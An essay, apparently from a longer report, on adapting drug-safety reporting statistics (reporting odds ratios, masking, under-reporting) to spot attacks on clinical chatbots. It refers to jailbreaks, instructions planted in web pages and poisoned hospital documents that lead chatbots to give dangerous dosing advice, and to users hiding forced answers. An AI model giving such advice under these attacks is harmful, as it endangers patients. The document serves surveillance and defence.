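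How strict the threshold should be depends partly on the consequences of a false alarm. For a chatbot, someone would spend some hours reading conversations, if they were saved, and I would expect a regulator to tolerate a fair number of false alarms. But their number grows with the number of comparisons. Fifty chatbot versions and 40 kinds of bad advice make 2,000 pairs, and if none had a real problem, chance alone could still push about 50 of them over a threshold based on a 95% interval. Tan and colleagues describe a likelihood ratio test designed for this problem. For each product, it finds the event with the strongest excess of reports, then compares that excess with the strongest ones in simulated tables that have no real excess.

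That protects against chance but not against bias. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes an early analysis that found more reports than expected of the nerve disease ALS among people taking statins. An FDA investigation and later population studies found no increased risk. For this reason, Cutroneo and colleagues call a pair over the threshold a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and reserve "signal" for pairs that clinical review supports.

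### A high ratio is not a high risk

The table does not record how much each version was used, so an ROR of 3.03 does not show that version A is three times as dangerous as the others. The ROR would be the same whether version A's rate of dosing reports per conversation was higher or lower than theirs. If version A held 1 million conversations and the other versions held 50 million between them, version A would have 18 dosing reports per million conversations and the others about 1.9, nearly a tenfold difference. If each group held 10 million, version A would have 1.8 per million and the others 9.4, so version A's rate would be about a fifth of theirs.

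The ratio can rise because a product gets better. Suppose version B has 6 dosing reports and 1,182 others, which gives an ROR of 1.01 against the same comparison group. Its developer then fixes crashes and billing errors, and the other reports fall by two thirds, to 394, while the dosing reports stay at 6. The ROR is now 3.03, with an interval of 1.32 to 6.96, so version B crosses the threshold although it has given no additional dangerous advice.

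Cutroneo and colleagues cite comparisons in which disproportionality measures had moderate to weak correlations with the relative risks found in controlled studies, and only for a restricted class of predictable reactions. They advise against using the measures to compare the safety of drugs, and ranking chatbots by ROR would be at least as misleading. They also warn against treating a low ratio as reassuring, since every ratio depends on what people report about the other products.

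### Choosing what stands in for the drug

Drug analysts have a natural unit for counting reports, the active ingredient. Li and colleagues converted brand names, misspellings and salt forms into ingredients before they built any tables. A clinical chatbot's answer depends on the model, on the application around it (including its instructions and filters) and, in a hospital, on the records and documents that the local installation can read. A regulator could therefore count reports by model, application or local installation.

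Counting reports by model version makes sense if a jailbreak exploits a weakness in the model, because every application that uses the model may then share the weakness. Pooling those applications also gives larger counts. But it hides differences between their filters, and those differences may be why Copilot and ChatGPT performed so differently in the consumer tests.

Reports can be grouped by application, which a patient can name. Companies also add filters and let chatbots open web pages at the application level, so this grouping suits detecting attacks through tampered input. Its drawback is that a product can change while keeping the same name. For example, an application can run on one model in March and a different one in October.

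Counting reports by deployment site would help detect a poisoned document in one hospital's library, which no comparison between models would reveal. Few sites will have enough reports for this, and their patients differ. A chatbot in a pain clinic answers more questions about doses than one in a skin clinic, so it will attract more complaints about them. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) gives a drug example from Dutch reports, in which diuretics had an ROR of 1.58 for signs of heart failure. This is unsurprising because doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure.

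When a chatbot is updated often, counting each release separately can hide a signal. Suppose that "version A" was six monthly releases, all with the same weakness, and the regulator counts each one separately. Each release has 3 dosing reports and 197 others. Its ROR is 2.75, a little lower than before because the other five releases are now in the comparison group, and the interval runs from 0.87 to 8.74. None of the six crosses the ROR threshold, although they crossed it easily when counted together.

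Pooling releases has the opposite drawback. Suppose only version A is vulnerable, and the regulator groups it with five releases without the vulnerability, each with 6 dosing reports and 1,182 others. The group has an ROR of 1.35, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.97, so pooling hides version A's weakness.

Nobody knows in advance which of these situations applies, so the database should record the model version, application and site in separate fields, and the screen should run at more than one level. Tan and colleagues mention an extension of the likelihood ratio test to whole classes of drugs, which might also work for families of releases. Screening at several levels means more comparisons and more false alarms, but that seems better than screening at only one and missing attacks that are detectable only at another.

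Patients will rarely know the model version. A developer could often work it out from the application and the date, but not if it was serving different versions to different users that day, or if a filter had passed the question to another model. A conversation identifier on the report would let the developer find the version even in those cases.

### Choosing what counts as the event

The event could be the dangerous advice or the injury that followed. Injuries already have codes in the medical vocabulary, and a patient can report one without understanding what the chatbot did wrong. But the method is poor at finding injuries that have many other causes. Cutroneo and colleagues say reporting databases work best for rare reactions that drugs usually cause, such as torsades de pointes, a heart rhythm disturbance. For heart disease and cancer, which are common anyway, they recommend health-care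 records. Much of the harm from bad medical advice would also be of kinds that are common anyway.

Dangerous advice is a more direct result of an attack than injury is, and a person can report it before anyone is hurt. Reporting depends on somebody recognising the advice as dangerous, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that patients or even specialists will. Even so, dangerous advice is the better main event to record for finding attacks on a chatbot, with any injury in a separate field so that reviewers can see which advice ended in harm.

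The category also needs to be the right width. Suppose coders had only one term, "incorrect advice", and version A had 60 reports of other kinds of wrong advice, against 940 for the other versions. Adding these to the dosing reports would give 78 for version A and 1,034 for the rest. The ROR would be 1.19, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.52, and the analysis would miss the dosing problem.

Drug-safety analysts have also had to study harms that lack their own term. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wanted to find drugs that kill bone tissue in places such as the hip. The standard vocabulary has no term for "avascular necrosis", so these cases are coded as "osteonecrosis", which doesn't specify a site and also covers a different disease of the jaw. Of 33,964 candidate reports, only 1,521 had a term that ruled out the jaw. The researchers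 had to sort the rest with rules that looked for dental complaints in the same report, and they removed 9,804.

Splitting categories too finely brings back the problem of small counts. If "dosing advice" became 18 categories, one for each medicine, version A might have only one report in each, below the usual minimum of three. If the coding scheme had levels, with "opioid dose too high" inside "dangerous dosing advice", analysts could count reports at either level. Coders often won't be able to tell a forced or planted answer from an ordinary mistake, so keeping only confirmed attacks would discard most of the evidence.

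### Under-reporting that cancels out

Most harms are never reported. Whether this distorts the reporting odds ratio (ROR) depends on which reports are missing.

Let A, B, C and D be the true numbers of incidents behind the four counts. Suppose that the chance of a report is a version factor multiplied by an event factor. The version factor is v₁ for version A and v₂ for the others. The event factor is e₁ for dosing advice and e₂ for everything else. On average the counts will be:

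a = v₁e₁A, b = v₁e₂B, c = v₂e₁C, d = v₂e₂D

Putting these into the ROR gives:

ROR = (v₁e₁A × v₂e₂D) ÷ (v₁e₂B × v₂e₁C) = (A × D) ÷ (B × C)

Each factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so all four cancel. A prominent "report a problem" button on version A would not distort the ROR if it brought in ten times as many reports of every kind. The ROR would also stay the same if people were far more willing to report an overdose than a rude reply, provided that this difference was the same for all versions. The factors do not all cancel in the PRR. If people became ten times as likely to report dosing advice from any version, version A's ROR would still be 3.03, but its PRR would fall from 3.0 to 2.76.

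If half of all reports are lost, the four counts become 9, 591, 47 and 9,353. The ROR is still 3.03, but its interval widens from 1.82–5.03 to 1.48–6.21. Under-reporting of this kind makes the estimate less certain without biasing it. Once fewer than about a fifth of the original reports remain, the interval includes 1 and the statistical signal is gone.

### Under-reporting that hides the signal

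The cancellation fails when the chance of a report depends on the particular combination of version and event, which is what differential reporting means. In general there are four separate chances, p₁₁ and p₁₂ for version A's dosing incidents and other incidents, and p₂₁ and p₂₂ for those of the other versions. Then:

reported ROR = true ROR × (p₁₁ × p₂₂) ÷ (p₁₂ × p₂₁)

If each chance is a version factor times an event factor, the fraction equals 1. Otherwise it can take any positive value, which can't be determined from the database. van der Heijden and colleagues derived this result for drugs and illustrated it with hair loss. Chemotherapy often causes hair loss, but patients and doctors accept it as part of treatment and rarely report it. Terbinafine, a drug for fungal nail infections, causes it much less often, but people do report it because few would accept losing their hair to treat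 their nails.

If two thirds of version A's 18 dosing reports never arrive and every other count stays the same, the table holds 6 and 1,182 for version A, against 94 and 18,706. The ROR falls to 1.01, with an interval of 0.44 to 2.31. Losing these 12 reports out of 20,000 removes the signal, whereas losing 10,000 at random did not.

Jailbreaks could easily produce this pattern. On most versions, people who receive dangerous dosing advice have asked an honest question and have no reason to hide it. If version A is easy to jailbreak, many of its dosing incidents will involve users who forced the answer and would rather not say so. These users might still report a crash or a billing error as readily as anyone else, so the underreporting would be concentrated in version A's dosing incidents, which are the reports that matter here.

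The distortion can also inflate the ratio. Qi and colleagues found an ROR of 157.9 for one HIV drug and bone death when they counted all American reports, but 6.33 when they counted only those from health professionals. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the cases. A lawsuit or a widely shared news story about version A's dosing advice could have the same effect.

Comparing two RORs can partly protect against under-reporting. Van der Heijden and colleagues looked again at diuretics and heart failure, separating patients who also took anti-inflammatory painkillers. The ROR was 1.29 without the painkillers and 3.04 with them, so the association was about 2.35 times as strong in patients who took both drugs. Under-reporting might have distorted both RORs, but if it distorted them equally, their ratio is unaffected.

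An analyst could apply this to chatbots by splitting the reports by whether the chatbot had opened a web page before answering. If version A's ROR for dosing advice were much higher in conversations with a web page than in those without, users' general reluctance to report version A's dosing advice could not explain the difference. This assumes the same reporting bias in both groups, which may be wrong, since someone misled by a planted page has little reason to suspect the answer. But such under-reporting would make the ratio of the two RORs too low, so a high ratio would still be worth investigating. The method needs enough reports in all eight cells, and the reports must include whether the chatbot used the web.

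### When an attack works on every version

Every measure so far is meant to detect a version that differs from the rest, but an attack may not create such a difference. Lee and colleagues' thalidomide attack worked on leading models from three companies, and once a successful wording is public, people can try it on any chatbot.

Suppose that before an attack, version A has 6 dosing reports and the other versions have 94, and that each version's number of other complaints stays constant. In the next period of equal length, the attack triples the dosing reports for every version.

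| | Version A: dosing | Version A: other | Other versions: dosing | Other versions: other | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6 | 1,182 | 94 | 18,706 | 1.01 |
| During the attack | 18 | 1,182 | 282 | 18,706 | 1.01 |

Reports of dangerous dosing advice have risen from 100 to 300, but the ROR has not changed because the tripling multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Version A's row during the attack is the same as in the original example, where the ROR was 3.03, and only the comparison group differs. The interval has also narrowed, from roughly 0.4–2.3 to 0.6–1.6, so an analyst would be more confident that version A was unremarkable.

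This is an extreme case of masking, in which many reports of an event for other products raise the expected count and hide a real excess. Qi and colleagues measured how strong ordinary masking can be, using 34 common drugs with no plausible link to bone death. Their RORs should have been around 1, but all 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16, because the database held so many reports of bone death for a few other drugs.

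Analysts can undo some masking by deleting the reports of the product responsible and recalculating. Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, give a formula for how much this will change the result. Suppose that of the 282 dosing reports for other versions, 200 belong to version C, which also has 2,306 other complaints. The remaining versions have 82 dosing reports and 16,400 others. The masking ratio for the ROR is:

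(1 + 200 ÷ 82) ÷ (1 + 2,306 ÷ 16,400) = 3.02

Multiplying version A's ROR of 1.01 by the masking ratio of 3.02 gives 3.05, the ROR the analyst would find after deleting version C's reports. A masking ratio near 1 would mean that deleting those reports barely changes the ROR. An analyst can calculate the ratio for every version to see which, if any, is hiding the other versions' signals.

It is uncertain how much this helps in practice. *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) found that removing the strongest masking product for each event in the European database produced 974 new statistical signals, some of them true. But it concluded that serious masking is rare in large databases and mostly confined to events that are seldom reported. *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection* (Ferrajolo,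 2018) found that removing vaccine reports changed the RORs of other products given to children, depending on how often people reported the same event after vaccination. Masking may be more common in a chatbot database than in large drug databases, because it would start small and any one kind of dangerous advice would seldom be reported.

Deletion works when one or a few versions account for most of the extra reports. If the attack has affected all versions, no unaffected version remains for comparison. Qi and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. Removing two groups of masking drugs raised the median ROR of their 34 controls from 0.16 to 0.38, but removing a third group raised it only to 0.44.

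A comparison group that the attack could not have reached avoids the problem. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared ADHD drugs with one another, but methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports. The study therefore repeated the analysis against all children's reports in the database, to check that methylphenidate's large share was not masking its own signals. For chatbots, nurse-staffed telephone advice lines could serve as the comparison group. If 100 of 20,000 reports about those lines concerned dangerous dosing advice, all the chatbot versions combined would have an ROR of 1.0 before the attack and 3.0 during it. For an attack planted in web pages, chatbots that cannot open web pages would be a closer match.

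The less the comparison group resembles chatbots, the less likely under-reporting is to cancel out. A caller can complain about a nurse's advice to the nurse's employer, while a chatbot user may not know whom to tell, and this difference in reporting may be larger for some complaints than for others. A dissimilar group is more useful for showing a change, such as the move from 1.0 to 3.0, than for judging how bad chatbots are at any one time.

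The simplest remedy is to compare the chatbots' reports during the attack with their reports before it. The rows of the table are then the two periods instead of two groups of versions. There were 300 dosing reports and 19,888 others during the attack, compared with 100 and 19,888 before it. The ROR is 3.0, with an interval of 2.39 to 3.77. This result is far clearer than that of any comparison between versions because it uses every version's reports at once.

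Raw counts are a poor substitute for this calculation because they rise whenever more people use chatbots or learn how to report. Li and colleagues found that the number of reports of the disorder they studied increased over the years, but its share of all reports fluctuated. In the example, dosing advice goes from 500 to about 1,490 per 100,000 reports, so growth in reporting cannot explain the difference.

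Cutroneo and colleagues describe how news coverage or a regulator's warning can increase reports linking a drug to an event without any new harm. A story about dangerous chatbot doses might likewise triple the reports by itself. They recommend comparing reporting before and after the publicity. If the rise began before the story, the story cannot have caused it. A large number of reports on another subject can also distort the trend, by reducing the share that concern dosing advice. In *An Exploratory Study of the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Spontaneous Reporting*, Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023) set out to test whether vaccine reports had disturbed signal detection in Europe in this way.

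Comparisons over time also need data from before the attack. A jailbreak that worked from the day the chatbots went on sale would already be in the baseline, and one that spread slowly over a year might never produce a jump from one month to the next. Checking every month also adds false alarms, which statisticians control with sequential tests. Even so, an attack that affects every version is more likely to appear in the overall trend for all chatbots than in a comparison between versions, so a regulator should plot that trend before asking which version is worst.

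## The record of spontaneous reporting for drugs

Regulators have run calculations like these on drug reports for decades, long enough for researchers to measure how much the reports leave out and how often a signal leads to a finding or action.

### How many reactions go unreported

Researchers measure under-reporting by searching thoroughly for reactions, for example by examining every patient on a ward or reading every file in a general practice, and then checking how many of them reached the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 such studies from 12 countries, which used a wide variety of methods. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. A quarter of the studies found 82% or less, and another quarter found 98% or more. For the same number of reactions, a regulator that misses 82% receives nine times as many reports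 as one that misses 98%.

Doctors are only somewhat better at reporting serious reactions. In five general-practice studies, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was still 95% for serious reactions. In nineteen studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, usually a reaction to a medicine, makes the skin die and come away in sheets, and it kills many of the people who get it. A doctor could hardly overlook it, yet few cases may be reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker et al., 2022) cites a Canadian study that counted 674 episodes over six years and found that only 4%, or about 27, had reached the national reporting programme. Some hospitals do much better. Staff at one Australian centre had reported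 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

Researchers still cite the 94% figure, as in *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention*, a study from Saudi Arabia. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that Germany has no current estimate of its own.

Newer local evidence also shows heavy under-reporting. Swiss law requires clinicians to report serious reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, studied four hospitals that had sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year. They searched the hospitals' 2023 diagnosis codes for admissions that a drug might have caused, read 814 charts and confirmed 200 cases. From these they estimated about 500 drug-related admissions a year, so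 the usual 18 reports would cover at most 3.6% of them. Screening a chart took a median of one minute, and preparing and sending a report took eight.

These cases were fairly easy to find because the hospital's coders had already recorded a drug as the likely cause. Hospitals have no such code for illness caused by bad advice. Of the 200 admissions, 56 were poisonings with drugs such as opioids and benzodiazepines. If a chatbot had recommended one of those doses, the report could easily have mentioned only the drug.

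Under-reporting also varies widely between reactions. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared American reports with the numbers expected from drug use, and estimated that between about 0.01% and 44% of statin reactions were reported, depending on the drug and the reaction. Even for severe muscle breakdown alone, the FDA received reports of an estimated 5.0% of cases linked to atorvastatin and 31.2% of those linked to cerivastatin. Cerivastatin was the more dangerous drug, but if all other reactions were reported at the same rate for both drugs, this gap would make its reporting odds ratio against atorvastatin about six times too high.

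### Why clinicians and patients do not report

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why clinicians don't report. In 56 of them, clinicians did not know what to report or how, and many believed that only serious reactions needed to be reported. In 55, they lacked time or interest, or kept putting off reporting. In a typical study, about a third of respondents gave each of these reasons. Little had changed since the group's 2009 review. Training increases reporting, but the effect fades.

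Other reasons for not reporting would probably matter more with chatbots. In 29 of the studies, clinicians were reluctant to report a suspicion, and in 22 they thought it nearly impossible to be certain that a drug was to blame. Doctors would be even more hesitant to blame a chatbot conversation they had never seen. Fear of a lawsuit, which came up in 19 studies, would be a particular problem when a manipulated answer enters a clinical note, because the doctor who signed the note would be reporting her own mistake.

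Familiarity also discourages reporting. In a survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 75.6% of physicians said one reason for not reporting a reaction was that it was already well known. Chatbot mistakes are also well known, so a clinician may feel that one more bad answer isn't worth reporting.

Reports about chatbots used at home would depend largely on patients, and much less is known about patient reporting. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies. In ten of them, patients failed to recognise a reaction or did not know they could report it or how to do so. Some thought reporting was the doctor's job, and others had a doctor who played the reaction down. Patients sent only 9% of all reports in 2014.

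Better-educated patients were more likely to report side effects in the three studies that found a difference by education. FDA research found that American counties with low reporting rates had more rural residents, more people with limited English and more American Indian or Alaska Native residents. The number of prescriptions dispensed per resident made no difference to reporting rates. If people turn to chatbots because they have trouble seeing a doctor, some of the heaviest users may live where people report least.

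### What the FDA did with its signals

Despite the missing reports, the FDA's database produces signals that the agency acts on. A 2007 law requires the agency to publish a list of these signals every quarter (Mintzes and Fuller, 2022, *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety*). One entry in the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* (2026) concerns an increase in allergic-type reactions among patients who received certain lots of Alyglo, an antibody product given by infusion. This pattern resembles a chatbot fault confined to certain releases.

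*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed the 603 potential signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019, about 48 in a typical year. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 (68.5%). Of those, 322 (78%) had led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label.

The list contains the signals the FDA chose to publish, not every pair that crossed a threshold, and it leaves out any harm that the database missed. The 78% therefore does not measure how accurate the statistical screen is.

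Dhodapkar and colleagues then checked whether other evidence supported the FDA's decisions on 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The agency had resolved 76 of these, and the researchers found relevant published research for 57. At least one study supported the agency's action for 17 of the 57 (29.8%). The researchers also looked at public assessments by Sentinel, the FDA's network for studying drug safety in insurance and medical records. Only four of the 76 signals had a relevant assessment, and none of these assessments supported the agency's action. Workshop slides from the Sentinel System (2024) help explain the shortage. Sentinel's main analysis system was insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns that the FDA raised between 2016 and 2021, often because the records lacked clinical detail.

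Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that the FDA may be acting on evidence it does not publish, or that it may need to evaluate signals more thoroughly. HCPLive quotes their conclusion that the agency has "a low evidentiary threshold" for adding new adverse events to labels. The first explanation could be true of some signals and the second of others. A low threshold is also defensible when the possible harm is serious and adding a line to a label has little downside, since a good study can take years.

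Warnings can turn out to be wrong. After reports of psychiatric side effects, the FDA put boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on two drugs that help people stop smoking, Chantix and Zyban, and required a trial. The trial found similar rates of psychiatric events in all treatment groups, among people with and without psychiatric conditions, and the FDA removed the boxed warnings (Racoosin, 2025). People taking either drug were more likely to stop smoking than those on placebo, so the warnings may have put some smokers off a treatment that would have helped them. A trial like this would be difficult to run on a chatbot, because the developer might replace the model before the results came in.

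### How reporting habits distort the data

*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,022 reports sent to the German medical profession's drug commission with 2,215 reactions recorded by trained staff in four emergency departments. People aged 80 or over made up 10.8% of the reported cases but 27.3% of the emergency cases. Cholesterol drugs were the most often suspected group in the reports, at 21.2%, but not among the top five in the emergency departments. The researchers excluded medication errors from both groups, so neither would include a patient who took the wrong dose on bad advice.

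Publicity can change both who reports and what they report. Graeff and colleagues report that after the media covered possible psychiatric side effects of hormonal contraceptives, patients' share of the reports rose from 23.5% to 98.6%, and the proportion involving anxiety or depression rose from 10.6% to 38.8%. A warning letter to doctors about cerivastatin raised the estimated share of muscle-breakdown cases that reached the FDA from 14.8% to 35.0%. Cutroneo and colleagues add that publicity about one drug can increase reports about related drugs, as happened with other statins after cerivastatin's withdrawal, but they note that recent studies have found publicity less important for signal detection than people once thought. A news story about one chatbot could still prompt reports about all of them, which would make the chatbot in the story look less unusual.

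New drugs may attract extra reports simply because they are new. In 1984 Weber proposed that reporting peaks about two years after approval, though not every drug has such a peak. Graeff and colleagues think this effect may partly explain the many German reports about PCSK-9 inhibitors, then a new class of cholesterol drug, but regulators were also asking doctors to report reactions to them. A chatbot whose model changes every few months might never get past the peak. If its latest version drew more reports than an older one, the difference could be due to novelty rather than greater danger.

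Familiar reactions can obscure unfamiliar ones. Doctors expect bleeding with anticoagulants, so they are more likely to report it, and a large number of bleeding reports can mask another drug's signal. Something similar can happen within a single report. The diet drug dexfenfluramine was known to cause high blood pressure in the lungs, but its damage to heart valves was a new discovery. According to Lexchin (2015), in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, many of the company's reports listed the lung condition first and the valve damage second, possibly to play down the discovery. A chatbot company could likewise describe the result of a planted instruction as an ordinary made-up answer.

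Duplicate reports can create a signal from a single patient. If a hospital, a patient and a manufacturer all report the same case of liver failure after antibiotics, and nobody links them, one illness meets the usual minimum of three reports. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the duplication in the FDA's data as sometimes "extreme", and say that no method of removing it has become standard. With chatbots, removing duplicates could also delete reports about real victims. If one tampered web page gave 50 patients the same advice on the same day, their reports might look like duplicates.

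Confounding by indication occurs when the illness that led to the prescription also raises the risk of the event. Diabetes increases the risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs can appear with pancreatitis in reports even if they do not cause it. Comparing diabetes drugs with one another reduces this problem. But a real signal can disappear if the comparison drugs also cause the event. This may happen when analysts compare a cancer drug that damages the heart only with other cancer drugs.

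This confounding could be severe for chatbots, because people often ask about symptoms they already have. A man who asks about chest pain and is diagnosed with a heart attack that evening may already have been having it when he asked. The chatbot harmed him only if its answer delayed treatment or made things worse, and a report that gives just the product and the diagnosis cannot show whether it did.

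### Testing the methods on known reactions

Researchers measure a statistical screen's accuracy against a reference set, a list of drug and event pairs for which it is supposedly known whether the drug causes the event. Sensitivity is the share of real reactions that the screen flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other pairs that it flags.

Most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low. As an invented example, suppose a regulator screens 10,000 drug-reaction pairs, of which 100 are real reactions, using a method with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The screen flags 60 of the real reactions and 990 of the other 9,900 pairs, so only about 6% of its alarms are correct. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, say that current methods produce a substantial proportion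 of false alarms, which regulators must spend time and money checking.

Researchers tested the usual signal-detection methods on the FDA's database, using a reference set from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, and found reasonable accuracy overall. Methods that accounted for confounding and masking did better, and some events were easier to detect than others.

The score also depends on how the researchers built the list. If the list leaves out an obscure but real reaction, a screen that finds it is charged with a false positive. *An Evaluation of Three Signal-Detection Algorithms* (2009) therefore used a broad list of reported adverse events to judge false positives.

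Doctors may report a reaction more often after a regulator confirms it and warns them about it. A screen tested on those later reports will then look better than it was when the warning was needed. Kefala and colleagues argue that a fair test should use only data from before the confirmation, but existing reference sets lacked the dates needed to do this.

One dataset for testing drug-safety screens draws on 17,763 current and past versions of the official product information for medicines approved centrally in the European Union, covering 1995 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V3, extracted the listed side effects, and two researchers checked the latest versions by hand. The dataset contains 110,823 drug and event pairs for 1,479 products, with the date each pair entered the product information. About three quarters of the side effects came from the period before approval. The remaining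 quarter, first listed after approval, matter most for testing whether a screen gives early warning.

Product information is an imperfect standard for testing a screen. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that it includes some reactions as a precaution, without evidence that the drug causes them. It also can't include a harm that nobody has recognised, so a screen could score well against it and still miss the kinds of harm that doctors and regulators have always missed.

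Chatbots have no comparable archive of confirmed harms. Researchers could build a partial substitute by recording when each attack began, which versions it affected and when the developer fixed it, then testing whether a screen would have flagged it in time. But this record would include only attacks that someone had discovered, so it would again miss those that drew little attention.

### Distinctive harms and common illnesses

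The Canadian skin reactions help explain how a system that misses most cases can still work. It received only about 27 reports for 674 cases in six years. But very few people get toxic epidermal necrolysis without taking a drug that can cause it, so three or four reports naming the same new medicine would be hard to dismiss as coincidence.

Spontaneous reporting is less likely to reveal that a drug is harmful when the harm is a common condition, such as a heart attack. Suppose two drugs each have a million users a year and each injures 50 of them. One causes a skin disease that would otherwise affect 2 of its users, so the total rises to 52, or 26 times the usual number. The other causes heart attacks, which would otherwise affect 3,000, so the total rises to 3,050, an increase of less than 2%. A doctor who sees one of the extra heart attacks has little reason to suspect the drug, so better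 reporting of suspected reactions would not help much.

Spontaneous reporting works best for rare, distinctive conditions that drugs usually cause, especially if they begin soon after treatment. It works badly for common illnesses with many causes. Cutroneo and colleagues add that people are less likely to report harms they would not expect from a drug's known effects.

Most injuries from bad medical advice would be hard to find on this scale:

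| Possible injury after bad advice | How unusual is the injury? | What would a doctor probably suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Limb malformations after taking thalidomide | Very unusual | The drug |
| Poisoning with a substance people seldom swallow | Very unusual | The substance |
| Opioid overdose | Common in emergency departments | The drug, and perhaps misuse |
| Uncontrolled diabetes after replacing treatment with ginseng | Common | The disease, or missed treatment |
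| Cancer found late after false reassurance | Common | The disease, or a delay in seeing a doctor |

Even in the easiest cases in the table, the injury gives a doctor no reason to look for a chatbot, whereas when a patient's skin peels off, the diagnosis itself is a reason to look for a drug. A rare poisoning would probably lead her to ask what the patient had swallowed, and she might then ask why. If a patient had uncontrolled diabetes, she might learn that he had stopped taking his tablets and assume he forgot. Her report will not mention the chatbot unless she asks where he got the idea or he volunteers it.

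## Existing reports of harm from medical AI

Regulators already have reports about medical AI, but most concern machines that take measurements or produce images. Chatbots appear mainly in expert rankings and voluntary lists of incidents.

### Reports about AI devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE, the FDA's adverse-event database for medical devices, for reports on 823 AI devices. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, of which 857 were of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and 2 of deaths.

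A laboratory machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports, and a blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 275. Together they make up 63% of the total, so a screen that compared a clinical chatbot with "all other AI devices" in this database would mostly be comparing it with these two products. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the 98% figure must be wrong, because the four most-reported product types account for only 82% in the paper's own breakdown.

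Babic and colleagues also counted how often reporters left important fields empty:

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

A missing date would be a bigger problem in a chatbot report than in most device reports, because the date is often the only evidence of which model version gave the answer.

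The event type field can also mislead. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, a heart-scan service gave a false all-clear to a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company recorded an injury, then found that its analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

Babic and colleagues suggest that an independent party investigate serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would make the database more accurate but worse at early warning, since spontaneous reporting depends on people sending in suspicions they can't yet prove. A separate field for the suspected cause would fix the problem with the glucose-monitor death reports without delaying them.

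Their objection to the idea of a "malfunction" is stronger. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease he turns out not to have, nobody can tell from his case alone whether it malfunctioned. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty, but no single patient's report would show this. An attack that made a chatbot stop recommending vaccines would create the same problem.

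*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, cites an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. The reports dated from 2015 to October 2021 and covered 25 devices, but 184 of them concerned a single mammography system. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, and only 14 were voluntary. In one report, the result from an electrocardiogram device led its user to delay seeking emergency care, as a chatbot's answer might.

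Only 18 of the 266 reports described a problem with how someone had used the device, but 10 of those 18 involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 that described a problem with the device itself. A jailbreak by a user is closer to the first kind of problem. The difference may exaggerate the danger of misuse, though, because people have little reason to report their own mistake unless it hurt someone.

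Many reports about AI devices don't involve the AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 of them for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 108 (25.2%) might involve the AI and that another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of those mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

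The best-known case in the Reuters investigation is TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In its first three years or so on the market, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After its maker added AI in 2021, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which by November 2025 included injuries to at least 10 people. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. The increase is worrying, but the reports don't give the number of operations before and after the change, so they can't show whether the risk per operation rose.

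### Devices with no reports

Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023, only 36 (5.2%) had a reported adverse event. Manufacturers recalled 40 of the 691, and 26 of those had no adverse event on record.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a wider search. They looked for 903 devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and 826 appeared in neither, including 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled.

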